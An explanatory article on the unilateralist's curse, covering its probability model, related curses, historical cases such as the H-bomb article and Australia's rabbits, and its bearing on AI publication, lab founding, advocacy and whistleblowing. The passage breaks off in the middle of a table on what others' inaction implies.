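# The unilateralist's curse in AI publication, lab founding, advocacy and whistleblowing

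## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful actions too often when any member can act alone and each relies on a private estimate of the action's value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, introduce it with a hypothetical example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help other researchers prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known.

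Nobody in this example meant any harm. The scientist who spoke weighed the same dangers and benefits as the others and came to a different conclusion. But because any one member could reveal the discovery, the person with the most favourable view of publication decided for everyone, even though a group vote would have kept it secret.

These scientists are in what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, in which each of several actors can cause or block something that affects them all, whatever the others want. The actors need not be individuals. In another of the paper's examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. Newsrooms are regularly in the same situation. When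 several of them know the name of a murder suspect whom prosecutors have not yet charged, a single editor can make it public. Biologists may face such a situation with gene drives, which pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, because a single release could spread the gene through a wild population.

The curse tends to arise in such situations when people act on their own judgment. Suppose a step would do more harm than good. Everyone's estimate of its value contains some error, so some people will think it worse than it is and others will think it better. If just one person overestimates it enough to think it worthwhile, it happens, and the chance of this rises with the number of people able to act.

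Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good and that they differ only in their estimates of what would serve it. Even if the actors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, the group will still act too often, because whether it acts depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's cooperation and any one participant can block it, which is known as spoiling. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. The veto gives each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council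 a similar power.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase was in use at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, by 2012, when Stuart Armstrong put it in the title of a technical report. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) made the full argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper from the same institute. The journal *Social Epistemology* published a revised version in January 2016, and most later discussion starts from that article.

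The unilateralist's curse takes its name and reasoning from the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to overpay. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces that idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. Their employer wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. The engineers also wanted to explain why companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than a local credit union would have paid them, excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap, even though the Gulf held plenty of oil and gas.

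Their explanation starts with how hard it is to judge how much oil lies under a piece of seabed. When several companies ask their experts to value the same tract, the estimates may be right on average but vary enormously, and the companies whose experts guess high tend to bid high. The winner is therefore likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high, and it pays for oil that is not there. Bids could differ widely. In the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

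Thaler also describes an experiment that shows the effect. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and small objects. Each jar was worth $8, which the students did not know. Their average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. Winners overpaid even though the students undervalued the jars on average, because an auction goes to the highest bidder however low the other bids are.

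Economists have often debated, sometimes hotly, whether the winner's curse exists outside the laboratory, according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research. Thaler reports two analyses of the Gulf of Mexico leases that disagree about whether the companies lost money on them. Even in the more favourable analysis, 12 of the 18 firms and consortiums that bid most often would have earned more by bidding less. Bidders who understand the problem can protect themselves by lowering their bids, and the same idea applies to the unilateralist's curse.

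Bostrom and colleagues hold that the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same basic structure but differ in what the actors want. A bidder wants a good bargain for itself, while the scientist at the conference wants what is best for everybody. The curses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. An oil company that overestimates a tract bears most of the loss itself, but when a scientist overestimates the value of publishing a virus, the harm falls on people who had no say.

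### Two historical cases

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, prepared to print an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, had worked out the design over six months from interviews, factory visits and published material. Every government that knew the secret had chosen to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues count four such governments, while *Atomic Secrecy*, an article in *The Progressive*, lists five countries that had built the weapon. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and they judged that publishing was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb.

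The United States government went to court to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the judge, Warren (1979), issued a temporary order against publication and then a longer-lasting injunction. He recognised that either error would be grave. Wrongly silencing the magazine would injure the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*). The government abandoned the case after newspapers published similar information, and the article came out that November.

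People who knew the subject well disagreed about publishing the article then and still could now. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Hans Bethe, one of the most eminent physicists of the century, supported the government, while Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, became the magazine's star witness. Morland and the editors were confident that the article would do no harm, as he explained in a talk posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. A reviewer of Morland's later book, in The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired*, thought he might have done "a monstrous disservice" to the cause of preventing nuclear war. Bostrom and colleagues decline to call publication an error and write that it is perhaps too soon to say. Experts still dispute whether any additional country has built a working hydrogen bomb since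 1979, so there is little evidence for judging whether the article helped one to do so.

The other case is much clearer. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, had rabbits sent from England to hunt on his estate. Many other settlers could have done the same. Austin supposedly remarked that "a few rabbits could do little harm", a quotation Bostrom and colleagues took from a 2007 magazine article. The rabbits multiplied, became Australia's most hated pest and ruined large areas of farmland.

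Genetic evidence ties the disaster to Austin's shipment more firmly than the older histories could. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread across thousands of kilometres, and the researchers traced its ancestry to the part of England where Austin's family had caught the animals. Austin's 24 rabbits had landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859, and their descendants advanced by about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest spread on record for an introduced mammal. Rabbits still cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million annually. In *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), lead author Joel Alves called this a reminder of the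 damage that "just one person, or a few people" can do.

The same study shows that Austin was far from the first to bring rabbits to Australia. Five domestic rabbits arrived with the first British settlers in 1788, and people imported more at least 90 times over the following 70 years, according to KVIA, an American news station. Most of those animals were domestic breeds, and their offspring either died out or stayed close to where they started. That experience seemed to support Austin's guess that a few more would do little harm, but his rabbits had wild ancestry, which probably made them better suited to the country. The curse depends on honest misjudgements like his, and none of the landowners who might have judged better could stop him.

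### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should lower their chance of acting or blocking alone by enough to cancel the curse. The reduction is enough if, were everyone in such situations to follow the rule, groups would be expected to act neither more nor less often than they should.

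The principle still allows people to act alone, and it leaves open how they should hold back. They might share their evidence before deciding, wait for a stronger case than usual, or let a vote or an institution decide. Bostrom and colleagues claim only a *prima facie* case for the principle, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. For example, a group that already discourages its members from acting alone may not need to discourage them further.

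### Four choices in AI

Several decisions in AI development have this structure, and describing them requires a few terms. A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so its developer cannot recall it after release. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some of them work at frontier labs.

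The choice closest to the vaccine case is whether to publish a dangerous result or model. A researcher may find a method that makes AI systems easier to misuse, or a company may train a model that could help people carry out attacks. Several other teams may have withheld similar work, but their restraint achieves little once one team publishes because it believes openness will do more good than harm.

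Founding a lab is a slower and usually more public decision. A group may believe that the existing labs are careless and that a new one under its own direction would make AI development safer. Everyone benefits if the group is right, but if it has overrated itself, one more company is racing to build powerful systems, and the people who turned down the same opportunity cannot undo the founding.

Outsiders tend to judge the AI safety field as a whole, so when one advocate campaigns publicly about extinction risk, a speech, protest or prediction can raise or damage the standing of colleagues who would have advised against it. Some people hold back for related reasons. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that a global moratorium on AI progress would be better than the status quo but was not campaigning for one in 2025, partly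 out of concern about a backlash.

Employees of frontier labs face the remaining choice when they learn something they think the public or the authorities should know. Any one of them can disclose it, though colleagues who have seen the same documents may think disclosure would be a mistake. *Whistleblowing as a Shield* (El Touny, 2026) argues that insiders who warn about unsafe AI meet with retaliation when they should be protected.

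## Why the risk grows with the number of people able to act

In each of these four choices, one person or team can decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how often this leads to a harmful act. The act has a true value for the common good, V*, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Any of N actors could carry it out. Each estimates V* with some error, so that the estimate equals V* plus the error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so one actor's error doesn't help predict another's.

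Suppose that the act is harmful. An actor goes ahead only if the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which takes an error greater than −V* (a positive number, since V* is negative). Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is x or smaller. Each actor then holds back with probability F(−V*). The act fails to happen only if all N actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

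P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They set V* at −1, so an actor has to overestimate the act's value by more than one standard deviation to think it worthwhile. A lone actor does so about 16% of the time and holds back the other 84%. With two actors, the chance that both hold back is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, so the chance that at least one acts is 29%. That chance rises to about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

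In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the probability of someone going ahead with a harmful act approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. But if errors have a maximum size, and the act is so harmful that even the largest error would not make it look good, nobody goes ahead.

The risk depends on how harmful the act is compared with the size of the actors' errors. If the ten actors' errors were half as large, the chance that at least one of them would go ahead would fall from 82% to 21%, not much more than the 16% for a single actor with the original errors. Very harmful acts are less of a problem than the growth with N might suggest, because few people misjudge them badly enough to go ahead. The curse does the most damage on acts that are moderately harmful and hard to judge. With ten actors and the original errors, the expected loss (the harm multiplied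 by the chance that it happens) is about 0.5 when V* is −0.5, 0.8 when it is −1 and 0.4 when it is −2.

Adding a person who can act alone can raise the risk even if that person is a better judge. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how organisations combine their members' choices, includes a formula for two members who differ in skill. For a project worth −1, the formula implies that the weaker judge approves about 38% of the time and the better one about 12%. If either can approve the project alone, it goes ahead about 45% of the time, compared with 38% if the weaker judge decides alone.

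### Why good acts still happen

Errors mislead people about good acts as often as about bad ones, but they rarely stop a good act when several people could do it, because all of them would have to be too pessimistic at once. If V* is +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while five actors all hold back only about 0.01% of the time.

Adding actors therefore makes a group more likely to do both good things and bad ones. Suppose half of opportunities are worth +1 and half are worth −1. A lone actor gains an average of 0.34 per opportunity. When five people can act, the average falls to 0.21, and with twenty it is only 0.02, because nearly everything goes ahead, good or bad. Extra actors would help if good opportunities were much more common. For example, five would do better than one if more than about 73% were good.

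Even if each person's judgment is unbiased, the group as a whole is biased toward acting, because others can make up for one member being too cautious but not for one member being too optimistic.

Bias would change these probabilities without removing the effect. Optimism makes a harmful act more likely even when only one person can carry it out, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism helps offset the curse in a small group, but the risk still grows as more people are able to act. If an act were worth −1 and everyone underestimated its value by 1 on average, the chance that someone would go ahead would be 2% with one actor, 21% with ten and 37% with twenty.

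The model assumes that people take their own estimates at face value. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the result depends on this assumption, because people who allow for the curse act less often.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, seems to suggest that larger groups should make better decisions. In the modern version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

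The actors in the model meet these conditions. Each correctly judges an act worth −1 to be harmful 84% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 97% of the time. Yet if any of the five can act alone, the harmful act goes ahead 58% of the time. The individual errors are the same in both cases, but a majority vote depends on the group's median estimate, while unilateral action depends on the highest one.

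Bostrom and colleagues note that as a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to move closer to the true value, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it. The table shows both trends for an act worth −1.

| Actors | Chance that someone acts | Chance that the average estimate is above zero | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | −1.00 |
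| 4 | 50% | 2% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 1% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | under 0.001% | +0.87 |

Twenty actors together have almost enough information to be certain that the act is harmful. But the most optimistic of them typically expects it to do nearly as much good as it would actually do harm.

### When people make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume independent errors, but people's errors are often not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that people who do not influence one another can still make related mistakes. Voters in a secret ballot may have heard the same misleading witness, and scientists who have never met may have learned the same flawed method. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

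Shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose that ten actors all make the same error in half of cases and make independent errors in the other half. When they share an error, they behave like one actor, and the chance that someone acts is 16% however many of them there are. When their errors are independent, the chance is 82%. The overall chance is therefore about 49%, and adding more actors can never raise it above 58%. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a model of organisations that combine people and AI agents, treats errors in the same way, with the agents either all sharing one error or each making their own.

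In practice, each person's error is probably partly shared with others and partly their own. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model errors this way and measure the overlap among 28 language models. The models cast 174,384 votes on whether evidence supported a claim, solutions to maths problems were correct, computer programs worked and answers to questions were true. On a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors), pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6, while repeated runs of the same model were usually close to 1.

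If the actors' errors in Bostrom and colleagues' example had a correlation of 0.6, the chance that someone acts would fall from 82% to about 49% for ten actors, and from 97% to about 58% for twenty. Twenty such actors would be about as risky as five independent ones. Language models offer only a rough guide to how much people's errors overlap when they weigh a decision such as publishing a dangerous result. The overlap probably varies a great deal. Colleagues at one lab who have read the same internal report are likely to share more of their errors than rival governments do.

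Overlapping errors lower the risk of the curse, but they do not improve anyone's judgment. In the example where ten actors share an error half the time, they miss an act worth +1 about 8% of the time, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Overlapping errors also make voting less reliable. Li and Hai calculate that if each voter is right 80% of the time, then with the correlations they found between open-weight models from different families, the group's error rate would still be 21% to 90% of a single voter's, however many voters joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group "cannot beat the facts" available to it, so more voters will not help if those facts are misleading.

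### When one refusal is enough

Spoiling follows the same mathematics with the signs reversed. Suppose a treaty would do good, with V* at +1, but takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. Each government will wrongly refuse if it underestimates the treaty's value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one government refuses is 58% with five signatories and 82% with ten, the same as for a harmful act that any one of them could carry out. A bad treaty is unlikely to take effect under this rule, because every government would have to overrate it.

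The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, comes close to this arrangement. It cannot take effect until it has been ratified by all 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors when it was negotiated. Nine of them have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. A conference declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the total at 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. A majority vote of the 44 would have brought the treaty into force long ago. It was still not in force in September 2026, thirty years after President Clinton signed it, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

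In the model, 44 governments with independent errors would all ratify a treaty worth +1 only about once in 2,000 attempts. Even a treaty worth +2 would succeed only 36% of the time. Honest misjudgement may not explain the nine missing ratifications, though, because governments also consider their own security and what their rivals are doing, which the model leaves out. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which presumably reflect national interests. But governments often defend a veto by appealing to the common good. When the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

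Well before Bostrom and colleagues, the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations in which either of two people can approve a project (polyarchies) with organisations in which both must approve it (hierarchies). *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) found that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. If each person approves 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, a polyarchy accepts 97% of the good and 29% of the bad, while a hierarchy accepts 71% of the good and 3% of the bad.

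When two people evaluate a project, requiring one approval or two changes the outcome only if one person approves and the other rejects it. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that one approval should be enough if such projects do more good than harm on average, and that both people should have to approve if such projects do more harm than good. A second approval is therefore more useful when bad projects are common or when their losses are large compared with the gains from good ones. This makes the curse a particular worry for acts that could be catastrophic, since one mistake could do more harm than many good decisions do good.

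### Mistakes that can be undone

Landowners in Victoria could not undo Thomas Austin's decision once his rabbits had spread, but people can reverse many other mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse is stronger when an act is irreversible but still applies when the act can be undone.

Being able to reverse a mistake reduces the harm it does but does not make it less likely. Suppose people can undo an act soon enough to avoid four-fifths of the harm, so that V* is −0.2 instead of −1. If the errors in people's estimates shrink in the same proportion, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead is still 82%, although the expected loss falls from 0.82 to 0.16. If the errors stay as large as before, the act becomes almost certain, because a small harm is easier to mistake for a benefit. People may therefore make the mistake more often when they know they can undo it.

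Undoing an act also takes time and money, and serious damage may occur before anyone notices the problem. If the same people can still act alone, someone who thinks the act worthwhile can repeat it after it is reversed. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could lead to a costly tug-of-war.

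## When the curse applies and when another problem is at work

The calculations so far depend on six conditions. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, lists most of them and adds that a situation only has to come close to meeting them for the curse to apply. Many real decisions fail to meet at least one condition, and some of those decisions need a different remedy.

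### The conditions

The curse applies only when several actors are able to take the step. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he told nobody, but when war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Galileo's defence of the view that the Earth moves around the Sun is a more doubtful case. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that it is unclear whether many other people could have done what he did. A sole actor may still be wrong, but there are no other actors to add to the risk.

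The curse also requires that one actor be able to bring about the outcome alone. Releasing an open-weight model meets this condition, and by 2025 several developers had similar models to release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. None of the three companies could have kept that level of ability out of public hands just by withholding its own model.

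The curse weakens gradually as an act requires more willing people. The digital minds essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI rights movement that no single advocate could start but any two could. If ten people judge an act whose true value is −1, with the same independent errors as before, the chance that at least one favours it is 82%. The chance is 49% for at least two, 20% for at least three, and about 0.2% for at least six.

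The unilateralist's curse applies only when the actors share a goal. In the essay's main example, ten organisations all want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems, and each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether now is the time to make the subject a national political issue. If it is too early, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues' example of twenty countries able to cool the planet meets this condition only if every government cares about the world as a whole. If a government cools the planet for its own country's benefit, knowing that others will lose more than it gains, the curse does not explain its decision, because it has not misjudged the effects.

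The curse applies only if the agents' estimates contain errors and some of those errors are independent. Scientists disagree about the benefits and dangers of gene drives, so any laboratory able to release one might have misjudged it. The curse does not apply if twenty governments all take their estimate of the effects of cooling the planet from the same climate model, or if an act is too plainly harmful for anyone to misjudge, such as poisoning a city's water supply.

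The curse applies only when each actor decides based on its own estimate. A newspaper editor who prints a suspect's name because it seems right meets this condition. American microbiologists did not meet it in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The agreement gave even scientists who thought the experiments were safe a reason to wait. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

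The curse applies only if the value of the act doesn't depend on who carries it out. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are equally dangerous whoever posts them online. Founding an AI lab may be different. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it, and that a careful company can lead the rest of the industry to behave better. If so, people who decided against founding a lab may have been right about the lab they would have run, but their decision is little evidence about a lab run by someone else.

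This dependence can also make matters worse. The digital minds essay points out that the actors with the poorest judgment are the most likely to take a bad step and are also likely to carry it out badly. The same may be true of people who are unusually willing to take risks.

### Races

In a race, fear of losing may lead actors to go ahead with something they all agree is bad. Suppose two AI labs each get a value of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Neither has overestimated anything, and sharing all their evidence would not change the result. They need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

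Much of the argument about the pace of AI in 2026 has this form. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing development. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

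A race can still begin with the kind of mistake the curse makes more likely. Rotblat broke his silence because he feared a German bomb, a fear based on an estimate he later thought too high. A government that overrates its rival's progress may start a race that better information would have prevented.

### Self-interest and differences in values

Some actors cause harm because most of it falls on other people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of open-weight releases in which a private lab weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself. If a release would earn a lab $2 million and do $10 million of harm, and the lab would bear a tenth of that harm, the lab gains $1 million while society as a whole loses $8 million. The lab could know these figures exactly and still go ahead. Making it pay for more of the damage would change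 its decision, but asking it to be more modest about its judgment would not.

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people who did not agree to it. The digital minds essay treats the unilateralist's curse as a special case of this, since anyone who acts alone by mistake also imposes costs on others. But an externality does not require a shared goal, and the usual remedies for the curse do. Colleagues who want the same thing can talk an over-optimistic member out of a mistake, but a factory owner who already knows that the smoke is making the neighbours ill would learn little from such a discussion.

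It is often hard to tell from the outside which problem is at work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry should not police itself. Karpf notes that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei may be sincere, but people with that much at stake may overestimate the good their own company does.

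People may also agree on the facts and differ about what matters. Two researchers might both think that releasing a model would speed up medical research and carry a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. One might accept the risk and the other refuse it because they weigh the interests of future generations differently. If they disagree only for this reason, neither has made an estimation error, and the second researcher's refusal gives the first no evidence about the consequences. The person most willing to release the model still decides for everyone, which may be a good reason to hold a vote, but for the sake of fairness rather than accuracy.

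In practice the two kinds of disagreement are mixed together. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research group Forethought, notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. Forethought doubts that people's deeper values are therefore close to agreement. Anyone who hears an objection to a risky act therefore has to find out whether the objector expects a different outcome, or expects the same outcome and dislikes it.

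### The optimizer's curse

A person with no rivals or colleagues can make a similar mistake when choosing among several options. The option that looks best is often one the person has overestimated, so it tends to disappoint. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this problem and showed that the expected disappointment can be substantial. If three projects are all worth zero and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking one will appear to be worth 0.85 on average.

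Both curses come from picking the highest of several uncertain estimates. In the optimizer's curse one chooser compares many options, while in the unilateralist's curse many people judge the same option. A funder choosing among twenty grant proposals faces the optimizer's curse even if no other funder exists. The funder can correct for it without consulting anyone by using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, as Smith and Winkler recommend. This generally means moving each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand, and moving it further when the evidence is weak.

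The optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse can occur together. If ten labs each choose the most promising of their many research ideas, every lab probably overrates its choice. If several of them are considering the same dangerous idea, it will be pursued if just one lab overrates it enough.

### Armstrong's reply

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument of the 2016 paper but doubts that it matters equally everywhere. He argues that societies have already built institutions that deal with much of the problem, often without intending to. Most cities could afford to start cooling the planet, for example, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. Governments settle such questions through slow negotiations, in which they share information and compare their estimates of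 the benefits.

Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. He thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, despite the risk of the curse when many others are doing similar searches, because a long series of later tests exists to find side effects. In the model, if ten researchers could each put forward a drug worth −1, there is an 82% chance that at least one would. If the drug then had to pass an independent review by someone no more accurate than the researchers, the chance of approval would fall to 13%. A second review would reduce it to 2%.

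In markets, society benefits when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people may think are worthless, even though most people may usually be right. Armstrong concludes that the curse is a fair warning to the individual entrepreneur, who is likely to fail, but not an argument against entrepreneurship. That conclusion depends on the losses falling mostly on the people who took the risk, so it would not apply to a business whose failure could harm millions of strangers.

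Armstrong names three areas where existing protections are weak:

- Tail risks are small chances of extreme harm. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists defended it with the usual safety reviews, which nobody had designed for a possible pandemic. Such disasters are so rare that there is little data, so experts' estimates vary widely and the curse is stronger.
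- Under-regulated areas lack anyone to catch a mistake. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, so the harm from lead in gasoline went unchecked.
- New technologies often arrive before any rules do. A large technology company can put a product in front of so many people that, if it proves popular, regulators are unlikely to be able to remove it afterwards.

Armstrong wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three.

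That forecast holds up well for 2026, though some protections now exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios. A danger of that size is hardly a tail risk in the usual sense, but experts still have no past cases from which to estimate it. In the United States, AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), although the Democrats' coming control of Congress might change that. National laws would still leave the gap that Bostrom and colleagues describe, because if each country decides for itself what to allow, the most permissive one decides for the rest.

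Some institutions are beginning to fill this gap. After Anthropic disclosed in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, the Trump administration took on what Axios called an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei writes that a White House accord recommended similar steps to other labs. These measures mainly cover what a few large companies do with their own models. They do much less to stop a researcher from posting a dangerous method or a developer from releasing weights in another country, and neither act has to pass a review like the later stages of a drug trial.

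Markets offer less protection in AI than they do for ordinary products. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the dangers worse. The pace of development is a poor example of the curse on its own, because competition and profit would push labs forward even if they all estimated the risk correctly. The curse fits better when a well-meaning person or team can do something irreversible in a single step.

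### A short test

These questions help to show whether the curse is the main worry about a proposed act.

1. Could several people or organisations do this, each without the others' consent? If only one could, the thing to check is that actor's judgment.
2. Would someone still be able to stop it before it did serious harm? If so, the act is closer to forwarding a molecule for testing than to releasing rabbits.
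3. If the act is harmful and everyone able to do it knew exactly what would follow, would anyone still go ahead? If so, the cause is a race, self-interest or a difference in values, and better estimates will not prevent it.
4. Did the people who decided against it use at least some evidence of their own? Ten people repeating one expert's opinion count for little more than one.
5. Would the result be much the same whoever did it? If an actor's case depends on being more careful or capable than the others, someone without a stake in the answer should check that claim.
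6. Is the actor relying on a private estimate, without having consulted the others or allowed for their views?

If the answers are, in order, yes, no, no, yes, yes and yes, the situation closely matches the model, and the actor should want a stronger case than usual before going ahead alone. The more people who could act, and the harder the result would be to undo, the stronger that case should be.

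## What other people's inaction should tell you

How much stronger that case should be depends partly on what the others have already done. If several people could have taken a step and none has, they may have judged it a bad idea, or they may never have thought of it. An actor who wants to learn from their inaction has to work out which is more likely.

### Silence as evidence

Suppose a researcher has a result that could help both attackers and the people defending against them. At first she thinks publishing it is as likely to do good as harm. She then analyses the question and concludes that publishing would do good. Her analyses of such questions are right 75% of the time. Ten other people with equally good judgment could have published the same result, and none has.

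Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The researcher would reach a favourable conclusion 75% of the time if publishing were good and 25% of the time if it were harmful. Her favourable conclusion is therefore three times as likely if publishing is good, so it raises the odds that publishing is good from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

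Now suppose that all ten of the others considered publishing and that each would have gone ahead after a favourable analysis. Each would refuse 25% of the time if publishing were good and 75% of the time if it were harmful, so each refusal divides the odds that publishing is good by three. One refusal cancels the researcher's own favourable analysis, two leave a 25% chance that publishing is good, and ten leave odds of about 1 to 20,000.

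That figure collapses if some of the ten never considered publishing. Let c be the chance that any one of them did, p the chance that a person judges correctly, and n the number of other people. Someone publishes only after considering the question and judging it favourably, which has a probability of cp if publishing is good and c(1 − p) if it is harmful. The full calculation is therefore:

odds that the act is good = odds after one's own analysis × [(1 − cp) / (1 − c(1 − p))]^n

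With ten other people and 75% accuracy, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each person considered publishing | Chance that publishing is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 64% |
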